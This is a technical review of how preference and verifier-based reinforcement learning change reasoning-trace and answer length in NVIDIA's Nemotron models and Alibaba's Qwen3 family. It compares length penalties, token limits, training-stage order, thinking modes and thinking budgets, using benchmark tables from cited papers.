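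The quality condition applies only to the bonus, so a short, poor response still benefits from the ordinary length adjustment. The condition also doesn't limit how large a quality gap the bonus can outweigh. Suppose that in a group of 16, the response with the shortest trace has the fourth-best answer, which scores 4.0, and the response with the longest trace has the best answer, which scores 4.9. If the two answers are equally long, the adjustment and the bonus together give the shorter response a one-point advantage, so it wins by 0.1.

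A response in the top fifth with both the shortest trace and the shortest answer gains two points, half the distance between scores of 1 and 5, relative to a response that is longest in both.

### What the 30% figure leaves open

The developers report that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. They don't say whether verbosity means the length of the trace, the answer or both. "During training" suggests a comparison with the start of the RLHF stage, but they might also mean a comparison with a run without length control. They don't give separate figures for chat and math, or name the benchmarks on which accuracy did not fall.

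These gaps matter for carry-over because the length terms applied only to preference prompts but could still have shortened math traces through the shared weights. Preference training did shorten math reasoning in Nemotron-Cascade, another NVIDIA model. The finished Nano solved 89.1% of the problems in the AIME 2025 math competition without tools, but this doesn't show how RLHF affected math reasoning, because the second RLVR stage could have restored any lost length or accuracy. Measuring math traces before RLHF, after it, and after the final stage would separate these effects.

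NVIDIA used the same terms again in a later model and again reported that they worked. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) credits the length adjustment and the bonus with curbing the rapid growth in tokens during RLHF.

An outside test suggests that a cut of this size can reduce how much a model improves from training. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B on 13,000 open-ended prompts with a Skywork reward model and varied the strength of NVIDIA's length terms. The table gives average results on three tests, which cover instruction following, hard chat prompts and creative writing. The last column shows how much of the improvement from training without length control remained. The starting model averaged 3,792 tokens and scored 20.5.

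| Weight of the length terms | Average tokens | Average score | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,207 | 32.0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 3,523 | 31.4 | 94.4% |
| 0.15 | 3,254 | 30.1 | 83.5% |
| 0.20 | 2,877 | 29.1 | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 2,644 | 28.2 | 67.2% |
| 0.30 | 2,236 | 26.7 | 53.5% |

With a weight of 0.20, responses were 31.6% shorter than without length control, and the model lost a quarter of its improvement. GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model, lost almost a third with a similar cut in length. GPT-4.1, a language model that may give longer responses higher scores, judged two of the three tests. But the score on the instruction test, which programs check, also fell, from 26.9% to 24.8% on Qwen3-4B.

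The test does not directly contradict NVIDIA's claim, because Weng and colleagues measured instruction following and chat quality, while NVIDIA refers to accuracy without saying on what. They converted the rewards to a scale from 0 to 1, so a weight of 0.20 was a fifth of the full range. Nano's weight of 0.5 was an eighth of its range, closer to the mildest setting in the table. But the spread of scores within each group matters more than the full range, and NVIDIA does not report that spread.

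Weng and colleagues attribute part of the harm to reversals like the one in the landlord example, where a length term makes training discourage a response that quality alone would favor. Their alternative calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage response. Length therefore can't change whether training favors or discourages a response. Qwen3-4B kept 102.0% of its improvement with responses 32.4% shorter, and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 98.4% with a similar reduction.

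Besides preventing reversals, the method strengthens the bonus when the favored responses have similar quality scores and weakens it when one is clearly better. With a fixed strength instead, Qwen3-4B kept only 82.0% of its improvement. The researchers were testing their own method, but the results suggest that shortening chat responses by about 30% need not lower quality much if the length term is well designed.

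### Longer traces and longer answers in Nemotron 3.5 Bolt

NVIDIA's developers had the same problem again with Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, a small model for voice assistants and game characters released in November 2026. They started from Google's chat model Gemma-4-E4B-it and trained it further with both RLVR and RLHF. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), traces and final answers both grew considerably during reinforcement learning.

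The developers increased the group-relative penalties on trace and answer length where the generative reward model scored the responses. In all the other environments, which cover tasks such as tool calls and output formats, they turned off overlong filtering.

This restored the penalty for running past the limit. Bolt's limits were low, at 4,096 tokens in thinking mode and 1,024 in non-thinking mode, so even moderately long responses could reach them. Nano's limit of about 49,000 tokens would have affected only extremely long responses.

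Nano's developers kept overlong filtering because it improved results on difficult reasoning tasks. But Bolt's developers wanted quick replies, so they counted a response that didn't finish in time as a failure even if its reasoning was good.

Bolt's developers tightened and loosened the length penalties in cycles, and also turned overlong filtering on and off. They report that this improved accuracy while keeping verbosity low. A constant penalty may teach a model to skip useful steps, and a looser phase would let it recover them. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a similar cycle for reasoning tasks, in which a phase that penalizes overlong responses alternates with one that has no penalty, to preserve exploration. The penalty applies only to responses that exceed a set budget, and it is larger on problems that the model usually solves.

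The developers give no penalty values or schedule for Bolt, and no run with constant settings, so their report is the only evidence that the cycles helped. The evidence on the finished model's length is better than it is for Nano. Across 21 benchmarks, Bolt wrote fewer tokens on average than Gemma-4-E4B-it, in both thinking and non-thinking modes, and had a higher average score. The model therefore ended up less verbose than it started, even though reinforcement learning had initially made it more verbose.

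This still doesn't show which reward caused the growth, because the developers changed the controls for both kinds of reward and do not report lengths for each environment. If they had raised the penalties only where the generative reward model scored the responses, shorter traces on tool-calling tasks would have suggested that the effect carried over. The results also can't show an effect on math, since neither the training environments nor the 21 benchmarks include a set of math problems.

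Bolt provides some evidence that length can come from imitating examples. The developers tried fine-tuning on responses from several other models before reinforcement learning. This helped with tool calls over several turns, but it made the model worse in conversation and more verbose, so they used reinforcement learning alone.

### Smaller length terms in Nemotron 3.5 Super

For a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA's developers combined RLVR and RLHF in one stage and sent each response to the scorer for its task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how they then trained separate teachers from the resulting model and distilled them into one model. The alignment teacher learned mainly from preference rewards, with a small penalty on the length of its reasoning. The developers do not give the size of the penalty.

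They also trained this teacher's generative reward model with a length penalty on its own reasoning, to make judging faster. The penalty shortens the judge's reasoning but doesn't remove any preference the judge may have for long answers.

A teacher model for video tasks used fixed thresholds instead of comparing responses. A correct response kept its full reward if its reasoning was at most 1,024 tokens long. Beyond that, the reward fell linearly to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stayed there. Unlike Nano's adjustment, this penalty disappears once all the traces are short enough, and it never favors a short wrong answer. If all the responses in a group are correct, though, dividing by the group's standard deviation would scale even this 5% difference up to a full-sized advantage.

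The fine-tuning data for Super, by contrast, encouraged longer reasoning. The developers removed reasoning examples shorter than 5,000 tokens to concentrate on problems with fully developed reasoning, so the model learned from long examples before any length penalty applied. They do not report how long its traces were after each stage, so the combined effect of the long examples and the later penalties is unknown.

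## Nemotron-Cascade: preference training that shortens math reasoning

Preference training lengthened thinking traces in Nemotron 3 Nano but shortened them in Nemotron-Cascade, a family of reasoning models that NVIDIA also released in December 2025. Nemotron-Cascade's scores on math and code rose during this training. The developers ran RLHF before any training with verifiers. They used no length penalty but cut off every response at 12,000 tokens. They credit this limit with encouraging brevity, but the reward model may also have contributed, and no published run separates the two effects.

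The developers measured trace length stage by stage on programming problems. For math, they report that reasoning became less wordy and repetitive after RLHF, but they give no token counts.

### One domain at a time

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Cascade RL, NVIDIA's method of training on one domain at a time: general preferences, then instruction following, math, competitive programming and software engineering. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers instead mixed prompts from all domains. With separate stages, each domain can have its own length limit, and updates on math don't have to wait for slow code tests.

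The developers started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained an 8B "unified" model with thinking and non-thinking modes, and 8B and 14B models with only a thinking mode.

Fine-tuning came first and encouraged long traces. The developers took the math and code examples from DeepSeek-R1 and a later version that reasons at greater length. For the second of two fine-tuning rounds, they raised the maximum length from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 and dropped math problems that R1 had answered in fewer than 2,000 tokens. They found that small and medium-sized models often wrote too much after this fine-tuning, leaving 15% to 20% of their AIME answers unfinished at 32,000 tokens.

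The developers trained the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 82,000 preference pairs, including some on science and code. It gives each response a single score. They took the RLHF prompts from the same pairs but removed the prompts on math and competitive programming, because they expected verifiers to score such tasks more reliably. In an early experiment, including the math prompts reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2%.

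RLHF lasted 800 steps for the 8B models and 900 for the 14B model, with eight responses per prompt. For the unified model, half the prompts in each batch used thinking mode and half used non-thinking mode. The reward model scored only the final answer, as in DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron 3 Nano. If a trace reached the length limit before the model gave an answer, the reward model scored the unfinished text, and the score was usually very low. The developers did not use overlong filtering, so these low scores counted in training.

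### Scores and trace lengths after each stage

The table shows the unified 8B model's scores after each stage. IFEval results are for non-thinking mode and the others for thinking mode.

| Latest stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 72.8% | 56.7% | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| RLHF | 75.0% | 67.2% | 90.1% | 50.1% |
| Instruction following | 75.2% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
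| Math | 81.9% | 67.4% | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Competitive programming | 80.5% | 71.5% | 87.8% | 90.7% |
| Software engineering | 80.1% | 71.1% | 87.9% | 90.2% |

RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 percentage points, more than twice the gain from the programming stage. It raised the AIME 2025 score by 2.2 points, and most of the later improvement came from the math stage. For the 14B model, RLHF added 9.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.7 on AIME 2025.

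On LiveCodeBench, traces became much shorter after RLHF at every level of difficulty. The instruction-following stage shortened them by another 20%. The math and programming stages then lengthened them.

The shortening after RLHF is evidence of carry-over, since the RLHF prompts included no competitive programming. The further 20% cut is even clearer evidence, because the unified model went through the instruction-following stage only in non-thinking mode. It wrote no traces during that stage, yet it wrote shorter ones on programming problems afterwards. The reward came from a verifier that checked only whether responses met the stated constraints. Wang and colleagues also observed lower entropy after this stage, meaning the model's choices of next token became less varied.

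Some of the accuracy gain after RLHF may come from the model finishing more responses within the tests' 64,000-token limit, since a response that never reaches an answer cannot be correct. The developers say that less wordiness and repetition helps the model reason within such a limit. They could measure this effect by comparing the share of unfinished responses before and after RLHF.

NVIDIA trained the Nemotron-Cascade models for at least twice as many preference steps as DeepSeek used for R1, yet their programming scores rose, whereas scores fell in DeepSeek's example of reward hacking. The Nemotron-Cascade models had only been fine-tuned before RLHF, so their responses may have contained more unnecessary text than R1's, and they may have had less reasoning skill to lose.

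The developers had earlier put math and code before RLHF. They switched because models that had been through RLHF started the math stage with higher accuracy and needed fewer steps. But in Yin and colleagues' controlled experiment, math before chat gave the highest math accuracy. The best order may therefore depend on how wordy the starting model is.

### The length limit or the reward model

The limit can encourage brevity, as a hypothetical group of eight responses shows. Suppose seven of them finish and score 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. On their own, they would have advantages from −1.5 to 1.5, so training would favor the better answers and discourage the worse ones. If the eighth response hits the limit and scores −6, its advantage is −2.64, and the other seven advantages are all positive, between 0.26 and 0.49. The update then mostly teaches the model to finish in time. Under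 the token-level loss, a cut-off trace of 12,000 tokens also counts for more in total than a short response.

The strength of this effect depends on how many responses reached the limit, which the developers do not report. If 2% did, independently of one another, the share of groups with at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

At 10%, it would be 57%. Chat prompts often need little reasoning, so the true share may have been low, at least late in training.

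The math stage shows that a limit can shorten traces even with overlong filtering. Its first round had a limit of 24,000 tokens, which cut off 30% to 50% of responses at first and about 15% after about 100 steps. The developers filtered out these responses, so the model wasn't penalized for running over, but it could earn a reward only for correct solutions that fit within the limit. In the programming stage, they turned filtering off and set the limit at 44,000 tokens or more, and traces grew. Whether the limit cuts off many responses therefore seems to affect trace length more than whether the developers filter them out.

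Another experiment suggests that the choice of reward model also matters. The developers applied the same RLHF recipe to an older NVIDIA model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, with reward models of different sizes. Responses tended to get longer as the reward rose with a 7B reward model, but their lengths were much more stable with the 72B one. The limit therefore did not prevent growth when the reward model favored longer responses. The 72B reward model did not sharply shorten responses, perhaps because AceReason had already been trained on math and code and had less surplus text to remove.

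The chat improvement from the large reward model also doesn't seem to come mainly from longer responses. In a test, the unified 8B model scored 91.0% on Arena-Hard after RLHF with the 72B reward model, or 89.4% after adjustment for length and formatting.

To separate the limit from the reward model, developers could start three runs from the same fine-tuned model and use the same prompts:

- The first would repeat the published recipe.
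- The second would keep the 72B reward model but raise the limit until almost no response reached it.
- The third would keep the 12,000-token limit but replace the reward model with a reward of 1 for any finished response and 0 for any unfinished one.

The limit would be unnecessary to shorten math traces if they shortened as much in the second run as in the first, and enough by itself if they shortened as much in the third. Turning on overlong filtering in the original recipe would be a weaker test, because traces in the first math round shortened with filtering on.

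Outside researchers can measure the missing math lengths because NVIDIA released a version of the unified 8B model from each training stage. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses these versions to track the effects of training. Running each version on the same math problems would show when traces became shorter, but not whether the limit or the reward model shortened them.

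### RLHF in thinking and non-thinking modes

The developers also compared three versions of RLHF for the unified model: only in thinking mode, only in non-thinking mode, and split evenly between the two. They tested all three in thinking mode on chat, math and code. The even split gave the best overall results, so including non-thinking training improved the model's performance in thinking mode.

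Nemotron-Cascade does not report trace lengths for these runs. The non-thinking run would be a useful test of the limit's effect, because responses without a trace seldom need close to 12,000 tokens. If this run still shortened math traces, the limit would be an unlikely explanation.

### The cost in strict instruction following

RLHF lowered the unified model's IFEval score from 70.8% to 50.1% and the 14B model's from 69.8% to 56.2%. IFEval checks exactly whether responses meet constraints such as word counts. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. The RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's, so training changed how the models responded to such prompts, and the reward model favored qualities that people like, which can conflict with a strict constraint. RLHF didn't harm all instruction following, since the unified model's score rose from 21.2% to 24.5% on IFBench, which tests other kinds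 of constraint.

The next stage more than restored the IFEval score, but it created the opposite problem. The verifier gives full marks to a badly written summary if it stays under the required 300 words. To protect chat quality, the developers trained the unified model in non-thinking mode during this stage. For the models that always think, they combined the two rewards:

r = 1 + sigmoid(z), if the response meets every constraint

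r = 0, otherwise

Here z is the reward model's score, normalized within the group as in GRPO, and the sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1. A response that meets the constraints earns 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above the mean and 1.27 if it is one below. Failing a constraint always lowers the reward more than poor writing does. But the reward model ranks the responses that pass, so any length bias it has could affect these prompts too.

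### Compared with Nemotron 3 Nano

The two recipes differ in several ways that could affect length.

| | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the start of RLHF | Fine-tuned Qwen3 base model | NVIDIA's own base model after fine-tuning and a round of RLVR |
| Reward model | 72B model that scores each answer separately | 235B generative reward model that compares pairs |
| Response limit | 12,000 tokens | About 49,000 tokens in the RLVR stages |
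| Overlong filtering | No | Yes, in the RLVR stages |
| Length terms in the RLHF reward | None | For both trace and answer |

Since so much changed at once, the opposite results do not show that one reward model has less length bias than the other. If Nano's RLHF used the same high limit as its RLVR stages, the limit would have done little to keep its traces short. After the first round of RLVR, Nano's traces may also have contained less repetition for RLHF to remove.

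Nemotron-Cascade 2, the successor released in March 2026, allows a closer comparison with Nano because it uses Nano's base model, the same kind of generative reward model and the same length terms. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the RLHF stage had a 16,000-token limit, did not use overlong filtering and lasted only about 30 steps. The developers published no run without the length terms. Such a run would have tested a low token limit with Nano's reward model.

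### A different order in Nemotron-Cascade 2

The new recipe moves preference training from first to fourth. The developers begin with instruction following, then train on a mixture of science questions, tool use and output formats. Next they distill from several specialists, and then they run RLHF. They finish with long documents, programming and software engineering.

They moved instruction-following training to the front because it can damage chat quality, which RLHF can later repair. With the new reward model, RLHF had little effect on instruction following, so they no longer needed to run RLHF first to avoid the drop seen in the first Nemotron-Cascade. They also stopped mixing modes during RLHF because this hurt instruction following too much. They say no single order suits every model.

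NVIDIA's other recipes support this. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts RLHF after general RLVR and software engineering training. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which covers a later model, describes RLHF followed by further reinforcement learning on tool use and software engineering.

Instruction-following training shortened traces in the first Nemotron-Cascade, but in Nemotron-Cascade 2, long training at this stage led to excessive token use. The developers then gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit. They trained the second version's instruction-following stage entirely in thinking mode and without a preference reward, which may explain part of the difference. The fine-tuning data could also have contributed. For programming problems without tests, the developers generally chose longer traces as examples, assuming they contained more thorough analysis.

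Other training with verifiers sometimes shortened reasoning traces, which the developers warn can reduce math accuracy. This may have happened in the first Nemotron-Cascade, where the thinking-only 8B model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 75.1% to 72.3% after the instruction-following stage. The math stage later raised it to 80.2%.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses distillation to recover such losses. The math teacher was the model after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, which could have shortened its reasoning. In a test with only math prompts, distillation raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. The paper does not report trace lengths for this test, so the gain may not have come from restoring longer reasoning.

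## Qwen3: separate modes and thinking budgets

Qwen3 is a family of open models that Alibaba released in April 2025. Its developers made reasoning optional rather than trying to shorten it everywhere. In thinking mode, the model writes a trace before it answers, and in non-thinking mode, it answers directly. This limits carry-over if the long reasoning that the model learned on math stays in thinking mode, because a user asking about a landlord can then turn it off.

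In tests on math and science, switching to non-thinking mode removed most of the length, but the answers still contained some reasoning habits. Because the modes share weights, training in one can affect the other. For example, training Nemotron-Cascade's unified model in non-thinking mode shortened its thinking traces. Alibaba replaced the mode switch with separate models in July 2025, though later Qwen models have it again.

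### Reasoning first, then both modes

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models, including Qwen3-32B:

1. The developers fine-tuned the model on long reasoning about math, code, logic and science. They left out problems that an older model could solve without step-by-step reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with GRPO to 3,995 hard problems, each with a verifier. The largest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.
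3. They fine-tuned the model on examples with and without thinking, a stage they call thinking mode fusion.
4. They applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of general task.

In the fusion stage, the thinking examples were the model's own responses to problems from the first stage. The non-thinking examples covered coding, math, creative writing, role-play and other tasks. A flag in the prompt set the mode, and if a conversation contained several flags, the last one applied. Thinking was the default, so some thinking examples had no flag. Non-thinking examples contained an empty thinking trace, so software can also turn thinking off by inserting one.

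The last training stage combined three kinds of reward. Rules scored tasks such as following instructions and formats, including obeying the mode flag. For tasks with a reference answer, a language model compared the response with it. A learned reward model scored open-ended requests. In describing this stage, the developers mention length only as something a user may specify, and they don't give the share of preference training in each mode. Preference training could have lengthened traces in thinking mode, as it did in Nemotron 3 Nano.

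The six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped these stages. They first learned to imitate larger Qwen3 models' responses in both modes, then went through on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek later used for V4. Most outside tests of the switch used these models.

### What each stage changed

The developers tested Qwen3-32B after the second, third and fourth stages. LengthCtrl is an internal test of creative writing with a required length.

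| Benchmark | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
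| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

Chat, instruction following and mode switching improved at both stages. The score on ThinkFollow, an internal test that inserts flags at random into conversations, was 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning. ThinkFollow measures whether the model uses the requested mode, but not whether a non-thinking answer contains the kind of reasoning that belongs in a trace.

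Performance on hard math and code fell slightly in thinking mode, by 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The developers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and they accepted the loss to make it more versatile. The AIME score averages 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, so the drop is probably not just chance. Most of the AIME drop came during fusion, before any preference reward, so the reward model is probably not the main cause. The code loss was split more evenly between fusion and the stage that followed. The developers do not report trace lengths for each stage, so we can't tell whether the model's reasoning had become shorter.

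The table also shows why a switch is attractive. After the final stage, thinking added 50.4 points on AIME 2024 but only one point on Arena-Hard. On LengthCtrl, the model did much better without thinking, though the score doesn't show whether its thinking-mode answers were too long or too short. Thinking slightly lowered most Qwen3 models' scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. For that test, the developers had capped the thinking traces at 8,192 tokens because the reasoning was too wordy.

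### How a thinking budget stops the trace

A thinking budget is a setting between the two modes. When the trace reaches the user's chosen limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence telling the model that time is short and it must now answer from the thinking it has done. The model then writes its final answer. Qwen3's developers did not train this ability directly. The Qwen3 Technical Report says it emerged from fusion, which taught the model to answer after both full and empty traces. On four math, coding and science benchmarks, the largest model's scores rose smoothly as the budget increased.

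The budget limits only the trace. Suppose the model would normally think for 5,000 tokens about the landlord question and then write a 900-token reply. With a budget of 1,000, it stops thinking after 1,000 tokens, but the reply can still be 900 tokens or more. The model can also continue its unfinished reasoning in the reply, where the user has to read it. Limiting the final answer requires a separate control, such as an instruction to be brief or a cap on the whole response.

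A cap on the whole response can cut off the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with one limit for the trace and answer together. At 256 tokens, accuracy was 87.5% in non-thinking mode and 18.0% in thinking mode, where 98.6% of responses hit the limit. Thinking mode caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it averaged 744 tokens and non-thinking mode averaged 153. A thinking budget avoids much of this problem because it leaves room for an answer.

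A budget also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model still tends to write long traces. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never ended their traces and, without a cap, scored near zero on benchmarks. The researchers made them usable by forcing them to stop after 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own responses, since larger Qwen models stopped much more reliably.

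Cutting a trace can also remove useful reasoning. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash in a bomb game that requires teammates to communicate. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit on thinking. Fewer teams ran out of time with the budget than with thinking off, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109 across 216 games. The shorter traces seem to have led more teams to act, but not more accurately.

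A budget of zero is also not always the same as non-thinking mode. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the two on questions about images and video. The prompts were identical for the Qwen3.5 models, but for Qwen3.8-27B and several Google models, the thinking prompt contained an extra flag or instruction, and accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with an empty trace than with thinking off. These models seem to have learned to answer differently when prompted to think, even if they are allowed no thinking tokens.

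### Separate models in July 2025

Three months after Qwen3's release, Alibaba updated it with separate instruct and thinking models. The instruct models have only a non-thinking mode. Nebius (2025), which hosts the models, quotes the developers as saying they would stop using hybrid thinking and train the two kinds separately "so we can get the best quality possible." In its documentation, the Qwen team attributes the change to "input from the community and insights from further research." Neither statement mentions length or reasoning that appears in non-thinking answers.

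In his blog post *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) called the split a reversal of the April design. Separate models let developers choose data and rewards for each use without compromising on the other, but they cost more to train and run, an expense that fusion was partly meant to avoid. The split wasn't permanent, since the Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.8-27B can again run with thinking on or off, according to *S1Arena-MM*.

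### Reasoning in non-thinking answers

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen3's switch turns reasoning off. It compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. The table gives average response lengths in tokens.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
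| MATH500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| AIME 2024 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |

Turning thinking off shortened responses by 64% to 82%, but they were still longer than the older model's. They also contained reflection words such as "wait," "hmm" and "alternatively," which the older model never used. Across all its answers to MATH500, Qwen3-8B wrote 646 of these words in non-thinking mode and 83,703 in thinking mode.

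A language model acting as judge found reasoning in at least 92% of the non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models. This figure may overstate leakage, because the judge counted any visible step-by-step reasoning, including ordinary worked solutions, and at least some prompts asked the model to reason step by step. The judge also did not assess Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose worked solutions might have received the same label. Qwen3's answers may be longer partly because it is a newer model that solves more problems.

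The researchers made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning three copies of a Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 math examples. They trained one copy only on examples with thinking, one only on examples without it, and one on a mixture of five thinking examples to every four non-thinking ones. On MATH500, the mixed model's responses in thinking mode were about as long as those of the thinking-only copy. In non-thinking mode, its responses averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the non-thinking-only copy.

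The thinking examples had therefore made non-thinking answers almost seven times as long, although some of the difference may be because the mixed model was trained on fewer non-thinking examples. The extra length was also useful, since the mixed model's accuracy in non-thinking mode was 77.4%, compared with 53.1% for the other model. On AIME 2024, the mixed model's non-thinking answers were only 46% longer and contained almost no reflection words. The researchers don't explain why the effect was so much smaller on harder problems.

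### Training choices that reduced the spill

Wang and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning data and found four changes that shortened non-thinking answers:

- **More data.** With 140,000 examples instead of 20,000, non-thinking answers became much shorter and averaged 776 tokens on MATH500.
- **Different questions for each mode.** Answers were longer when the model saw both a thinking and a non-thinking response to the same question.
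- **More non-thinking examples.** A moderate increase in their share shortened non-thinking answers with little effect on thinking mode.
- **Thinking first.** Training on thinking examples alone, then on both kinds, cut the average with 20,000 examples from 2,214 tokens to 870 on MATH500, and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME 2024.

The last change is similar to the order Qwen3's developers used for their largest models. The researchers suggest that long thinking examples dominate mixed training and make the shorter style harder to learn, but they did not test this explanation.

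Their final recipe uses 140,000 examples and trains on thinking first. It keeps both responses to each question, because using different questions would have halved the data. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it shortened non-thinking answers on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and cut reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%.

On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and math questions, non-thinking answers fell from 2,014 tokens to 957, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. These results do not support the researchers' conclusion that the recipe maintains accuracy. The reasoning that had spilled into non-thinking answers was apparently helping the model. Removing it separates the two modes more cleanly but may make the non-thinking mode less accurate.

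### Separate weights for each mode

If shared weights carry reasoning habits from one mode to the other, giving each mode some weights of its own should reduce that transfer. Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by giving every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode, and leaving the rest shared. The flag in the prompt determines which one each layer uses for the whole response. Training on a thinking example therefore never changes the feed-forward weights used in non-thinking mode.

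The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's separate non-thinking models, and fine-tuned it on 27,000 thinking traces and 27,000 direct answers. The comparison model had the ordinary architecture and was trained with the thinking-first recipe. On AIME 2024, separate weights shortened non-thinking answers from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and raised their accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. On GPQA-Diamond, length fell from 2,514 tokens to 736, and accuracy stayed at about 46%. Thinking-mode accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 60% with either architecture.

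This supports the idea that reasoning behavior spreads through the shared weights. But when training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new architecture's non-thinking answers were longer than the comparison model's on three of the four benchmarks. Separate feed-forward weights don't guarantee short answers, and the attention weights are still trained on both modes.

Results from the same paper also show how Alibaba's separate non-thinking model compares with the earlier Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode.

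| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking: tokens | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12,506 | 23.3% | 9,932 | 63.3% |
| MATH500 | 1,583 | 82.6% | 1,813 | 94.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2,679 | 47.0% | 445 | 42.3% |
| MMLU-STEM | 484 | 86.0% | 296 | 87.5% |

The separate model was much better at math, which fits Alibaba's claim about quality. But it still wrote almost 10,000 tokens per AIME problem and used more reflection words on those problems than the earlier model did. So a model without a thinking mode can still reason at length in its answers. Because the two models were trained differently, the comparison can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

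The lengths also depend on the test. The 2025 paper measured about 4,600 tokens for the same non-thinking Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, compared with 12,506 here, possibly because the two tests used different limits on response length. It is therefore safer to compare lengths within one test than across tests. These tests also cover only math and science. Wang and colleagues report that leakage persists on open-ended questions too, but the length of everyday chat replies in non-thinking mode has been studied much less.

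### How NVIDIA's developers taught control

Nemotron 3 Nano has the same two controls as Qwen3, but its developers trained the model to use both during the first fine-tuning stage. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, they removed the reasoning trace from a random 10% of samples to teach the model to answer without thinking. They truncated another 3% of traces to various budgets and kept the original final answers. Nano was therefore trained on examples of unfinished thinking, whereas Qwen3's ability to answer from unfinished thinking emerged without direct training. If these shares applied evenly to Nano's more than 18 million samples, about 1.8 million had no trace and 540,000 had a shortened one.

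This method could help keep non-thinking answers short. In most examples, much of the reasoning is in a separate trace before the finished answer. When the developers remove the trace, the model learns to write the answer directly, without "wait" or repeated checks. But the answer may depend on the removed steps. If the developers cut a trace from 8,000 tokens to 1,000, the result in the answer may come from the missing 7,000, and the model could learn to state results without deriving them. The developers do not compare 10% and 3% with other shares, so the best proportions are unknown.

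NVIDIA's developers taught Nemotron 3.5 Bolt control through reinforcement learning, starting from a Google model that already had both modes. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* describes how they used every sample in both modes, with two non-thinking samples for each thinking one in a batch. They also measured each task's difficulty separately for the two modes, because a task that is easy with thinking can be hard without it.

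The ratio of samples differs from the ratio of tokens. If every response reached its limit, two non-thinking responses would total 2,048 tokens, half as many as one thinking response. Under a loss that weights every token equally, thinking mode could still dominate the update. Bolt's developers chose the ratio to improve accuracy in non-thinking mode, and they controlled wordiness mainly with length penalties and limits. They published no run with a different ratio.

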